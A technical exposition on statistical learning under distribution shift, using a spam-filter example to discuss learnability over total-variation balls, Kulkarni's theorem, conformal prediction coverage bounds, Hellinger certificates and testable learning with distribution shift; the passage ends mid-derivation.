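Suppose the filter's only input is a message's serial number, which lies between 0 and 1. The concept class consists of all finite subsets of [0,1]. Each subset is a blocklist, and a message is spam if its number is on the true list. Under P, serial numbers are uniformly distributed, so a number has probability 0 of being on any given finite list. Mail is therefore legitimate with probability 1, whichever list is true, and the filter that blocks nothing (the empty set) has zero error under P without any training data.

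Now a new sender with N = 1,000,000 fixed serial numbers starts sending a share ε = 0.02 of the mail, using each number equally often. One fair coin toss per number decides whether messages with that number are spam. The million numbers together have probability 0 under P and 0.02 under Q, so the total variation distance is 0.02. Some finite blocklist still labels every message correctly.

A learner trains on 10,000 labelled messages from Q. About 200 of them come from the new sender, so the learner finds out the labels of about 200 of the million numbers. For the others it has no evidence, and any answer is wrong half the time. A given number is missing from a sample of m messages with probability (1 − ε/N)^m, so the learner's average error is at least

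(ε/2) × (1 − ε/N)^m = 0.01 × 0.9998, or about 1%.

The error depends on nearly a million independent coin tosses, so it rarely falls much below this average, and it exceeds 0.995% with probability above 99.999%. The filter that blocks nothing can err only on the new sender's mail, so its error never exceeds 2%. Its error also averages 1%, so training has gained practically nothing.

The calculation holds even if the learner knows which million numbers the sender uses. If the learner doesn't know them, the sender can do more damage by picking the numbers at random and using all of them for spam. An unseen number from this sender then looks like any other number. A new message is spam with probability 2%, so the learner's best answer is "legitimate", and every learner has an average error of about 2%. In the worst case, no learner does noticeably better than the filter that blocks nothing.

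More data would eventually help against this sender. Halving the 1% average error takes about 35 million examples, enough for the learner to see half of the serial numbers. But the ball around P, the set of all distributions within ε of P, also contains a Q with a billion serial numbers, and halving the error on that Q takes about 35 billion examples.

Each Q in this ball is learnable on its own. For any target accuracy, finitely many serial numbers account for nearly all of Q's probability on individual numbers, and the learner can memorise their labels. But no single sample size is enough for every Q in the ball. A PAC guarantee requires one, because its sample size may depend on the accuracy and the confidence but not on Q.

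### Any class with infinite VC dimension

The example needs only a set of N inputs that the class shatters, meaning that it can label them in every possible way. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines the usual argument against distribution-free learning, in which the probability is spread evenly over a large shattered set and the labels can be arbitrary bits. Mixing that distribution into P at rate ε gives a Q within ε of P and reduces the forced error from about 1/2 to about ε/2.

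In the serial-number example, ordinary mail is always legitimate, so its labels carry no information about the million disputed numbers. But in another class of rules, the labels on ordinary messages could encode a rule's whole blocklist, and a learner could then try to infer the blocklist from ordinary mail.

We can deal with this by counting:

1. Each label is one bit. For a given set of 10,000 training messages, the learner can receive at most 2^10,000 different sequences of labels, so it can output at most 2^10,000 different filters.
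2. There are 2^1,000,000 ways to label the million disputed numbers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single filter gets fewer than 44% of the numbers wrong for at most a share e^(−7,200) of these labellings.
3. Even 2^10,000 filters together do so for a share below 10^(−100).

For almost every labelling, the learner therefore mislabels at least 44% of the disputed numbers, and its error under Q is at least 0.44 × 0.02, or 0.88%. If N grows while the number of examples stays fixed, this share approaches 50%, so no learner for a class of infinite VC dimension can guarantee an error below ε/2 on every distribution in the ball, whatever sample size it chooses in advance.

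The VC dimension of a filter for real email is finite, because there are only finitely many messages up to a given length. The calculation still applies, since it used only one shattered set of a million inputs. With 10,000 examples, a class with VC dimension one million has the same forced error as one with infinite VC dimension.

### Kulkarni's theorem

The general result is more than thirty years old. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, a report from MIT, proved that for any reference distribution and any positive radius, the following three statements are equivalent:

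- For each accuracy, there is a limit on the length of list needed to approximate every rule in the class, and the same limit holds for every distribution in the ball.
- The class has finite VC dimension.
- The class is learnable over the ball.

Metric entropy is the logarithm of the length of the shortest such list. Benedek and Itai's criterion uses the same lists, but only for a single known distribution. A list of one filter is enough when the serial numbers are uniformly distributed.

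Half of the theorem is immediate, because a class with finite VC dimension is learnable under every distribution, including those in the ball. For the other half, Kulkarni considers mixtures Q = (1 − ε)P + εD, where D can be any distribution. If two filters disagree on a share s of the mail from D, they disagree on at least a share εs of the mail from Q. A list that is accurate to εα under Q is therefore accurate to α under D. So if the lists have bounded length over the ball, they have bounded length over all distributions, which requires the VC dimension to be finite.

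A class with infinite VC dimension may or may not be learnable under P alone. The finite blocklists are learnable under the uniform distribution. The class of rules "spam if the k-th binary digit of the serial number is 1", with one rule for each k, is not learnable under it, because any two rules disagree on half the mail, so no finite list can approximate them all. Both classes have infinite VC dimension, so neither is learnable over any ball of positive radius.

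The theorem has a technical condition, which Kulkarni takes from the standard result for distribution-free learning. *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011) explains that learnability under every distribution always implies finite VC dimension, but the converse requires certain sets in the proof to be measurable, meaning that they have well-defined probabilities. This condition is met for emails and other finite texts because there are only countably many of them.

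Kulkarni and Vidyasagar (1997), in *Learning decision rules for pattern classification under a family of probability measures*, extended the result to any family of distributions that contains a total variation ball. They conclude that, as far as "uniform consistency" is concerned, "nothing is gained by this knowledge about the distribution". Uniform consistency means that for every accuracy, however fine, one sample size suffices for the whole family. The knowledge can still help at coarser accuracies. For example, a company that knows only that its serial numbers are within 0.02 of uniform can guarantee an error of at most 2% without any data. If it knew nothing about the distribution, no learner could guarantee an error much below 50%.

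### Errors just above ε are achievable

The same holds for every class that is learnable under P. Some learner reaches an error only slightly above ε on every Q in the ball, with a sample size fixed in advance. It works like this:

1. Before seeing any data, the learner takes a finite list that is accurate to α under P. Whatever the true rule is, the list contains a filter whose error under P is at most α.
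2. By the bound for fixed models, this filter's error under Q is at most α + ε.
3. The learner tries every filter on the list on labelled mail from Q and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. Its error under Q is at most α + ε plus a sampling margin.

With 1,000 filters on the list and a million labelled messages, the margin is about half a percentage point at 95% confidence. The company can make α and the margin as small as it likes, but doing so does not reduce ε.

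The learner must choose from the list rather than accept any rule that fits the data. Kulkarni illustrates this by adding a rule that amounts to "block everything" to the finite blocklists. Suppose that rule is true and P is uniform. After 10,000 examples, all of them spam, the blocklist of exactly those 10,000 numbers fits the data perfectly but misses all future spam. A learner that chooses between "block nothing" and "block everything" gets the right answer from a single example.

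If a class is learnable under P but has infinite VC dimension, the lowest error any learner can guarantee over the ball is therefore between ε/2 and ε. Where it falls depends on whether the learner can recognise the disputed inputs. In the serial-number example, this error is ε because the new sender's numbers look like all the others. If every new message carried a mark that never occurs under P, the learner could choose the label of each unfamiliar marked message by coin toss and guarantee an error of about ε/2.

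This also explains why an arbitrarily small radius can change whether a class is learnable. At radius 0, the finite blocklists can be learned to any accuracy. At a radius of one in a billion they can't, but the forced error is also only about one in a billion. A company that needs an error below 5% loses little at a radius of 1%. If it needs an error below 0.1% at that radius, no theorem about P can guarantee it unless the class is simple enough for the company's sample or the company knows more about the shift than its size.

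In the flood example, the low-degree algorithm had 44% error at a total-variation distance of 3%, far more than any shift of that size makes unavoidable. The learner that searches a list would have kept its error just above 3%. But these lists can be too long to search in practice, so the method is mainly useful for proving how low an error the data allow.

### Restricting the direction of the shift

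A total variation ball is hard to cover because Q can put its new probability anywhere. If we restrict where it can go, a class can be learnable to any accuracy even under much larger shifts.

Suppose work mail, newsletters and delivery notices each have a fixed distribution, and only their shares of the mail change. Kulkarni proves that a class that is learnable under each of finitely many distributions is also learnable over all their mixtures. This guarantee holds even if the mail changes from all newsletters to all delivery notices, which may be a total-variation distance of 1. If the distribution can instead shift in any way within a distance of 0.001, a class of infinite VC dimension has no such guarantee.

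Kulkarni and Vidyasagar cover the broader case of totally bounded families. For every α > 0, such a family has a finite set of distributions such that every member of the family is within total variation distance α of at least one of them. They show that a limit on list length across the family is enough for learning. This works because we can join the lists for these finitely many distributions. One of the distributions is within α of Q, so the joint list contains a filter whose error under Q is at most 2α, and we can make α as small as we like. With a ball, the learner had only P to start from, and P's distance from Q stayed at ε.

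A company may also know that its mail belongs to one of several families, each with its own learner, but not which one. Kulkarni runs all the learners and keeps the filter that makes the fewest mistakes on fresh mail. For 12 families, an error tolerance of 1% and a confidence of 99%, his formula requires about 25,000 extra examples.

Finiteness is essential in these results. One labelled example is enough to learn any class over the family of distributions that each produce only one message. But mixtures of these distributions include the uniform distribution on every finite set of messages, so a class of infinite VC dimension isn't learnable over the mixtures. *Closure properties of uniform convergence of empirical means and PAC learnability* (2001) shows that adding the limits of a family's distributions always preserves learnability, but adding all mixtures and their limits may not.

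### Why there is no simple criterion for other families

Benedek and Itai conjectured that a class is learnable over a family of distributions whenever a single bound on list length holds for all of them. This is true for total variation balls, but Dudley, Kulkarni and colleagues disproved the general conjecture in 1994 with a counterexample in *A Metric Entropy Bound is Not Sufficient for Learnability*.

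Hopkins and colleagues give a similar example. Suppose each message has infinitely many features with values 0, 1 or 2, and feature i alone decides the label. Feature i is 0 for spam and 1 for legitimate messages, with equal probability, and is never 2. Every other feature j is usually 2, and takes the values 0 and 1 with probability 1/log₂(j + 255) each.

If the learner knew i, the problem would be trivial. To find i, it must look for a feature that matches every label in the sample. But the probabilities shrink so slowly that other features always match by accident, however large the sample is. With ten examples, more than ten billion of the first 2^100 features match by accident on average. A filter based on the wrong feature has an error of 50%. Yet for each i on its own, a finite list is enough at any accuracy, and the limit on its length is the same for every i.

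Since list length isn't enough, Hopkins and colleagues ask how much a learner has to find out about Q. They consider learners that use unlabelled mail to estimate how often each pair of rules disagrees. When any distribution is possible, a learnable class always allows accurate estimates for all pairs at once, which amounts to learning Q up to a small class-based distance. For restricted families the relation is looser:

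- **Enough for learning:** the estimates are accurate for most rules, and the learner knows which rules those are. List length must also have a common limit.
- **Necessary for learning:** the estimates are accurate for most rules, but the learner may not know which.

Neither condition is an exact criterion. In the example with infinitely many features, the learner can estimate the disagreements perfectly for most rules, but it can't identify which estimates are accurate, and it can't learn.

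Hopkins and colleagues construct a class that is learnable to every accuracy even though no learner can identify which of its estimates are accurate. Suppose every message is a noisy copy of one hidden pattern of a million bits, each bit flips with probability 10%, and a message is spam if one particular bit is 1. Then 90% of the mail has the same label, whichever bit decides it, so a learner can reach an error of 10% by giving every message the most common label in a small sample. But it can't determine the hidden pattern with certainty. In five examples, about ten of the million bits will have flipped every time, and nothing in the sample identifies them. Hopkins and colleagues build their class by combining such problems, with ever more bits and ever less noise. They know of no exact criterion for arbitrary families.

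### When computing time is the limit

A class with finite VC dimension is learnable over every ball if the learner has unlimited computing time, but it may not be if time is limited. For example, DNF formulas have fast learners when features are independent, but Blanc and colleagues point to strong lower bounds in the distribution-free setting.

Let D be a distribution on which no efficient learner can achieve error below β, and let Q be (1 − ε)P + εD. A filter with error below εβ under Q must have error below β under D, because a fraction ε of the mail under Q comes from D. With ε = 0.02 and β = 0.4, it seems that no efficient learner can achieve error below 0.8% on Q.

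The obvious proof, which uses an efficient learner that succeeds on Q to learn under D, has a gap because we can't supply the labelled examples the learner needs. It needs them from Q, where 98% come from P, but ours come from D. We can generate inputs from P, but we can't label them without knowing the rule we are trying to learn. Counting bits doesn't solve this problem, because the data now contain enough information and only computation time is limited.

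The conclusion is false for some classes. In Pérez-Guijarro's construction, the labels of a few special inputs reveal a secret key. Let P give equal probability to 100 such inputs, and let D be the uniform distribution. Learning from D alone is hard, but about 530 examples from Q are enough, on average, to reveal the whole key.

The gap closes if the hard rules all agree on nearly every input from P. We can arrange this for DNF formulas by setting aside k features and changing each hard formula so that a message counts as spam only if all k are 1. Each changed formula is still a DNF formula with the same number of terms. Under the uniform distribution, all k features are 1 with probability 2^(−k), so we can label every input from P as legitimate and almost never be wrong. With k = 20 and 10,000 examples, the chance of even one wrong label is below 1%. We then set the same k features to 1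 in every example from D, so the hard part of the problem stays as hard as before.

So if DNF formulas are hard to learn in the distribution-free setting, it is also hard to get an error below εβ over a ball around the uniform distribution. Here β can be close to 1/2, because boosting would turn any efficient learner that does slightly better than guessing on every distribution into an accurate one, which the hardness assumption rules out. The limit for efficient learners is therefore again about ε/2.

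For other classes, the proof works if D remains hard for a learner that also receives labelled examples from P. This holds if D is hard even for learners that can request the label of any input they choose, because such learners could request the labels of the inputs from P. This assumption is stronger than ordinary hardness, and it fails in the example with the secret key.

As in the case without a time limit, the argument doesn't rule out errors somewhat above ε. DNF formulas are constant-depth circuits, so the bound of about 3ε for the outlier-removal algorithm of Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan applies to them.

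## Certificates that assume a limit on the shift, and whether the limit can be checked

A company can certify a filter it has already trained, even if no learner can guarantee low error on every nearby distribution. A certificate is an upper bound on the error under Q, stated with its assumptions and confidence level. The simplest certificate combines a test on P with the bound for fixed models.

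### A test result plus the radius

Suppose the finished filter labels 3,000 independent messages from P without a mistake. The company then builds its certificate in three steps:

1. A filter with error p under P passes all 3,000 tests with probability (1 − p)^3,000. This is below 5% for every p above 0.1%, so the error under P is at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence.
2. The company assumes that Q is within ε = 2% of P.
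3. The error of a fixed model rises by at most ε, so the error under Q is at most 2.1%.

With 30,000 tests and no mistakes, the certificate improves only to 2.01%, and no number of tests on P can bring it below 2%. If the company could justify a radius of 1%, the certificate would fall to 1.1% with the original 3,000 tests.

The 95% confidence covers only the risk of an unlucky test sample in step 1. If the true distance is 5%, the error under Q can reach 5.1%, and repeating the tests on P would never reveal this.

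Published guarantees often have this form. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) concerns a rule for stopping a solver before it has finished a hard planning problem. The rule succeeds on new problems from the shifted distribution with probability at least

1 − α − ρ − √(ln(2/δ)/(2c)),

where α is the failure rate the user aims for, ρ is the total variation radius, c is the number of calibration problems and δ is the chance of an unlucky calibration set. At δ = 0.05, the last term is 2.5 percentage points for 3,000 problems and 0.25 points for 300,000. The radius term stays the same.

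### Sets of labels that contain the truth

The stopping rule uses conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage.

Suppose a second model routes mail to ten departments and gives each department a probability. Let the score of a department be 1 minus its probability, so that a high score means a poor fit. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works like this for a coverage of 90%:

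1. Take 999 labelled messages that nobody used for training, and compute the score of each message's true department.
2. Find the 900th smallest of these scores. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new message, list every department with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the new message comes from the same distribution as the other 999, the score of its true department is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. That score is therefore among the lowest 900 with probability 90%, in which case the list contains the true department. The argument works for any model, but a bad model produces long lists.

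Now suppose the new message comes from Q instead. Once the company has fixed the threshold, whether the list contains the true department depends only on the new message and its true department, so the probability that it does falls by at most ε. Averaging over all possible calibration samples gives coverage of at least 1 − α − ε under Q, where 1 − α is the coverage under P. Correia and Louizos (2025) give a short proof of this kind in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*.

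*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result, in which every calibration message may have its own distribution. Swapping the new message with a calibration message may change the distribution of the whole sequence, and coverage falls by at most the average of these changes over the calibration messages. For independent messages, each change is at most twice the distance between the two messages' distributions, because a swap affects two positions. When all calibration messages come from P, this bounds the loss at about 2ε, so the direct argument gives a better bound.

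The general result is more useful when the mail drifts, because it also covers a method that gives recent messages more weight. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each message. With 3,000 equally weighted calibration messages, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 30 percentage points. If each message instead counts 1% less than the next newer one, the bound limits the fall to 2 points. However, the threshold is then less stable, because it depends in effect on only about 200 recent messages.

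Barber and colleagues tested this on electricity data from two Australian states, where a model had to predict how much power flowed between them. The target was 90%:

- Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the true values, with a long stretch of low coverage in the middle of the period, when the flow was harder to predict.
- The weighted method covered 89.0%.
- When they put the data in random order, which removes the drift, the ordinary method covered 89.9%.

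The loss was larger in an experiment on the 2020 US election. The ordinary method, trained on counties in the Eastern time zone, had only 74.3% coverage on the rest of the country.

One can use the weighted method without knowing a radius, and Barber and colleagues expect rough knowledge of the drift to be enough for choosing good weights. But without a limit on the drift, the theorem gives no numerical guarantee of coverage. Barber and colleagues leave open whether one can tell from the data that coverage will hold.

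### Correcting for the shift in advance

If the company knows ε, it can restore the 90% by aiming for higher coverage under P. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which adapts earlier work by Cauchois and colleagues, shows that if the total variation distance between P and Q is at most ε, a set with coverage β under P has coverage of at least max(0, β − ε) under Q. To guarantee 1 − α under Q, the company therefore has to aim for 1 − α + ε under P.

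| Radius ε | Coverage to aim for under P | Threshold among the 999 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 900th smallest |
| 2% | 92% | 920th smallest |
| 5% | 95% | 950th smallest |
| 9.9% | 99.9% | the largest |
| 10% or more | 100% or more | none, so every list names all ten departments |

Once ε reaches α, no useful set can meet the guarantee. A share α of the mail could be new messages whose true department is always the one the model scores lowest, and only a list of all departments is sure to include it.

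Below that limit, the correction makes the lists longer. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes an experiment in which the ordinary method missed its target after a shift. The corrected method exceeded the target but gave looser bounds. In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to get smaller prediction sets by training the model so that its scores change less under the shift. On six datasets, their sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method, but coverage could still miss the target by about 3.2 percentage points.

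The correction is often larger than necessary, because coverage depends only on events of the form "the score is at most t". The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest change in the probability of such an event. It can be tiny even when the total variation distance is 1, as with the even and odd spam scores earlier. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example where the total variation bound guarantees no coverage, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound allows an interval with 90% coverage.

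However, this distance depends on the true labels' scores, so measuring it directly requires labelled mail from Q. A company that has such mail could calibrate on it instead. Correia and Louizos avoid needing labels by using the fact that the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of any label. From this they bound the loss of coverage, averaged over all target levels, though they acknowledge that the bound can be loose. They also describe a variant that often works well in practice, but it relies on an ordering of the scores that they observed in most cases and can't guarantee.

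*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses another weakness of total variation distance. The paper allows every score to move by a small amount and a small share of scores to move by any amount. If a change like the new footer shifts every score slightly, the company can cover it by adding a small margin to the threshold. Total variation is the special case in which the small movements are zero.

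For language models, *C-GRPO* (2026) proves the same kind of coverage bound and tests it on a model calibrated on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a coverage target of 88%. Coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But two sets of questions with practically nothing in common have a total variation distance near 1, and subtracting that from 88% leaves no guarantee. The result is therefore evidence about those particular questions and hardly tests the bound.

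### A certificate for black-box models

Some certificates measure the shift in other ways. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance. To compute it, multiply the probabilities of each outcome under P and Q, take the square root and add up the results. This sum is called the affinity, and

H = √(1 − affinity).

H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The two months of work mail, newsletters and delivery notices have a total variation distance of 0.08. Their affinity is 0.9932, so H is 0.082.

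For error rates, we can derive the certificate in a few lines:

1. Let e be the filter's error under P and e′ its error under Q. If we record only whether each message is labelled correctly, the affinity can't fall, so √(ee′) + √((1 − e)(1 − e′)) is at least 1 − H².
2. Write e as sin²θ and e′ as sin²θ′. The left side is then cos(θ′ − θ).
3. The angle can therefore grow by at most φ, where cos φ = 1 − H², and

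error under Q ≤ sin²(θ + φ),

as long as θ + φ is at most 90 degrees. This agrees with the formula of Weber and colleagues. Their general theorem covers any loss between 0 and a known maximum, and needs only the mean and variance of the loss under P.

The Hellinger certificate can be better or worse than the one based on total variation, depending on the kind of shift:

| Shift | Error under P | Total variation certificate | Hellinger certificate |
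|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery notices grow from 10% to 18% of the mail | 1.4% | 9.4% | 5.4% |
| A new kind of message takes over 1% of the mail | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |

Hellinger distance is small for a change in common messages and large for the arrival of new ones. If the filter's error rate on each type of mail is the same as in the earlier example, its actual error under Q in the first row is only 1.72%, so both certificates are far too conservative.

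Weber and colleagues' main advance was scale. Earlier certificates typically used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far inputs must move on average to turn one distribution into another. Those certificates required limits on how sharply the model's loss can change, which are hard to compute for large networks. Weber and colleagues instead treated the model as a black box. They certified EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 image classes, and language models on restaurant reviews and sentence pairs. They describe the ImageNet result as the first out-of-domain certificate at that scale that is low enough to be informative. All their certificates account for sampling error at 99% confidence.

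They also compared the certified limits with actual errors under 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes, using an image dataset and the reviews. The errors stayed within the limits by a clear margin, as one would expect if none of the random changes was the worst possible.

In another experiment the gap nearly disappeared. The model learned to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9 from training images in which the first group was green and the second red. It relied on the colours and failed when the test images had them reversed. If 10% of the test images have reversed colours and the model misclassifies all of those and no others, its error is 10%. The total variation distance is then 0.10 and H is 0.227, and both certificates give exactly 10%, ignoring sampling error. This is the worst case for a fixed model, and it arose from an ordinary training procedure.

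In both checks, the experimenters built the shift themselves, so they knew its size. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from real data is largely an open problem.

*C-RAG* (2024) applies their bound to language models that look up documents before answering, and also requires a given limit on the distance. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance and computes sound limits on how sensitive a network is to changes in its input. It assumes covariate shift, and its limit on the distance is either prescribed or an upper confidence bound computed from data.

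### Training against the worst case

A company that can compute the worst case within a radius might also train its filter to minimize it, which is called distributionally robust training. Sutter and colleagues consider it a natural tool for small shifts.

For a total variation ball and ordinary error, choosing the filter with the lowest worst-case error gives the same result as choosing the one with the lowest error under P. A filter with error e under P has a worst-case error of e + ε, up to a maximum of 1, and ε is the same for every filter. At ε = 1%, two filters with errors of 2% and 3% have worst cases of 3% and 4%, so the company would choose the first one either way. The same is true of the Hellinger ball, because sin²(θ + φ) also increases with e.

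An exception arises under covariate shift when two filters both have zero error under P but only one also correctly labels the messages that P never produces. That filter has the better worst case, but data from P can't show which one it is.

With other losses, the choice can change. In the worst case, the expected loss rises by exactly ε times the difference between the largest possible loss and the mean loss on the share ε of the mail where the loss is lowest. Suppose the largest possible loss is 10 seconds and ε is 2%. Filter A has a loss of one second on every message. Filter B has no loss on half of the messages and a loss of 1.98 seconds on the rest, so its mean is slightly lower, at 0.99 seconds. But A's worst case is 1 + 0.02 × 9 = 1.18 seconds, and B's is 0.99 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.19 seconds. The order can reverse only if the two means are within ε times the largest possible loss of each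 other.

Robust training matters more when it can lower the largest loss. Suppose a filter is right on 98% of the mail under P and reports one fixed confidence for every message. Under log loss, the best confidence to report is 98%. With ε = 2%, the filter may be right on only 96% of the mail, which makes 96% the best confidence. Reporting 96% instead of 98% leaves the filter's labels unchanged, lowers the worst-case loss from 0.176 to 0.168, and raises the loss under P from 0.098 to 0.104.

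In practice, learners usually minimise log loss or a similar substitute for error, so robust training can also change the predicted labels. But the worst-case error is still e + ε, so the change lowers it only if it lowers the error under P.

### Tests can refute a radius

Every certificate so far depends on ε, and a company can easily discover that the value it assumed is too small. It can get a lower bound on the distance by testing a trained classifier in the earlier guessing game, using fresh messages, half from each month.

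Suppose this classifier is right on 54% of 10,000 fresh messages. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true accuracy is at least 52.8% with 95% confidence. The total variation distance is at least twice the true accuracy minus 1, or about 5.5%, so a certificate that assumes a shift of at most 2% no longer applies.

As with the class-based distance, a classifier that fails to separate the months gives no upper bound.

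### Confirming a radius can take exponentially many samples

The problem arises even when a good classifier exists. In their 2025 paper on lifting, Blanc and colleagues use a classic example that they credit to Paninski (2008). Let P give equal probability to all strings of n bits, and let Q give equal probability to the strings in a secret, randomly chosen half. A string falls in that half with probability 1 under Q and 1/2 under P, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 1/2.

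An observer who doesn't know the chosen half can learn something only from repeated strings:

1. As long as no string occurs twice, the sample is a random sequence of different strings. Because the half was also chosen at random, every such sequence is equally likely under P and Q.
2. Under Q, two given draws match with probability 2/2^n. With m draws there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance of any repeat is below m²/2^n.
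3. For m = 2^(n/2)/20, this chance is below 1/400.

The observer therefore needs on the order of 2^(n/2) samples. For example, if a message has 60 yes-or-no features, n = 60 and 2^(n/2) is about 1.07 billion. Even with 54 million samples, the observer almost never sees a repeat, and the data look the same whether the distance is 0 or 1/2.

This restricts every method for certifying a radius. Suppose a method's upper limit on the distance is correct 95% of the time, whatever Q is. With 54 million samples, the method must give a limit of at least 1/2 in more than 94% of runs, even when Q equals P. Adding that limit to the filter's error gives a certificate above 50%.

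Smaller distances are even harder to detect. If we mix P and this Q so that the distance is only 2%, the expected number of repeated pairs is just 0.16% higher than under P. An observer counting repeats would need about two trillion samples to distinguish this increase from chance.

Real months are never exactly identical, so the company needs to measure the distance rather than just test whether it is zero. According to Blanc and colleagues (2023), estimating the distance from the uniform distribution takes on the order of 2^n/n samples, which is about 2 × 10¹⁶ at n = 60, ignoring constant factors.

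These results are for the worst case, and the distance is much easier to estimate for some distributions. If mail came in only 1,000 types, a million messages from each month would be enough to estimate it with an average error of at most about 0.03. A company can always sort its mail into 1,000 types, but it would then be estimating the distance between the two mixes of types. That equals the full distance if the messages within each type have the same distribution in both months. Otherwise it is only another lower bound. The survey of conformal prediction in control cites a method for estimating total variation distance from samples, but the random-half example means that any such method needs assumptions about the distributions to give a valid upper limit.

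### Assumed radii and past shifts

Since a company has so little chance of measuring ε, it can make the limit on ε a condition of use. It then claims only that the error is at most 2.1% if the mail stays within 2% of P. This claim remains correct even if the mail shifts further, but somebody still has to decide whether the condition will hold.

This decision is easier if the company starts from the error users can accept. If they can accept 5% and tests support an error of 0.1%, the largest tolerable radius is 4.9%. The company can state this number without predicting anything about next month. If it then uses a classifier to show that the distance is at least 5.5%, the certificate no longer supports the 5% limit. The filter's error may still be within that limit, since the shift may have little to do with its mistakes.

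The alternative is to learn from past shifts. The distances between past months are as hard to measure as the next one, but a company that labels some mail every month can measure how much its filter's error changed. Suppose it has 19 such changes, and the next one is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The next change then has a 5% probability of exceeding all the earlier ones, so the largest past change is an upper limit on it with 95% confidence. This is conformal prediction applied to months instead of messages, and it needs no radius. For 99% confidence, the company would need 99 past changes, or more than eight years of monthly data.

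The assumption about ranks can fail for the same reasons as an assumed radius. Spammers who have just found a gap in the filter produce a change unlike the previous 19, and a training period can reveal little about the crises that follow it, as in Poudel's stock-market data. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) addresses this problem for networks of users who each have their own data. It treats each user's data distribution as a draw from a larger population of distributions and lets that population shift too, within a limit. In its experiments with images of different resolutions, the certified limits followed the actual losses closely. But someone still has to choose the radius that limits the population's shift.

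I would therefore rely on past changes for routine drift, when there are many of them and nobody gains from making the filter fail. For attacks and new uses, past data give little support for any number, and an assumed radius at least makes the assumption visible. A company with unlabelled mail from Q can also bound the error without measuring the full distance, because the certificate needs only the change in the probability of mistakes. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) gives such a bound.

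## Certificates from unlabelled deployment data, and models that abstain

A certificate that assumes a radius is reliable only if that assumption holds. Once October's mail starts to arrive, a company can check much of what it would otherwise have to assume, even without labels. Depending on the result, it can use the filter on all of October's mail, not use it at all, or let it classify some messages and pass the rest to staff.

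### Accepting or rejecting a whole month

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, call the all-or-nothing version TDS learning. The learner receives labelled mail from P, whose inputs must follow a known distribution such as the uniform one, and unlabelled mail from Q. It then either rejects October's mail or accepts it and outputs a filter. It makes two promises, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

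- If the learner accepts, the filter's error under Q is at most α. This assumes that one rule in the concept class gives the true labels in both months.
- If the inputs have the same distribution in both months, the learner accepts.

Either promise would be easy to keep alone, by always rejecting or always accepting. Neither requires any assumption about October's inputs.

The promise about error limits how often the learner accepts and then outputs a bad filter, but an individual acceptance can still be untrustworthy. With δ = 1%, the learner may, for some Q, accept only one sample in a hundred and output a bad filter every time it does. Raising the success probability also takes a special method, because the usual one compares candidate filters on labelled mail from Q, which the learner doesn't have.

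### Checking averages instead of distance

Suppose a message has 100 yes-or-no features, and under P each is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A message is spam if thirty particular features are all present, and the concept class has one rule for every choice of thirty. Under P, about one message in a billion is spam. A million training examples almost certainly contain no spam, so a learner can't find out which thirty features matter. A filter that blocks nothing is nearly perfect under P, but it would be wrong about every message if Q produced only spam.

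To rule this out, the learner can look at products of five features, counting a feature as 1 if present and 0 if absent. If all five are among the true thirty, their product is 1 for every spam message, so the share of spam is at most the product's average under any distribution. Under P the average is 1/32, or 3.1%.

The five features to use aren't known in advance, so the learner checks all 75 million products. With 110,000 October messages, every measured average is within one percentage point of its true value, at 95% confidence. The learner accepts if no measured average is more than one point above 1/32. If it accepts, the filter's error under Q is at most 5.1%.

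Measuring the total variation distance would take far more data. By the earlier argument about a random half of all strings, even telling a distance of 0 from a distance of 1/2 takes on the order of 10¹⁵ messages when there are 100 features. The check on products does not measure most of that difference, so a Q that is uniform on a random half of all strings would almost certainly pass it, and the 5.1% limit would still be correct.

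The general method of Klivans and colleagues has the same structure. Label spam +1 and legitimate mail −1.

1. For every rule f in the class, there must be two polynomials of degree at most k, one never above f and one never below it on any possible message. The average squared gap between them under P must be small. These are called sandwiching polynomials, and the learner doesn't need to know them.
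2. The learner averages every product of at most 2k features over October's mail. If any average differs noticeably from its value under P, it rejects.
3. Otherwise it fits a polynomial p of degree k to the labelled September mail by least squares, and outputs the filter that answers with the sign of p.

A "transfer lemma" then carries the error across. The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is itself a polynomial of degree at most 2k. Its average is a weighted sum of averages that the learner has checked, so it is nearly the same in both months. The true rule f is usually not a low-degree polynomial, but it lies between the two that are. In either month, therefore,

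mean of (p − f)² ≤ 2 × mean of (p − lower)² + 2 × mean of (upper − lower)².

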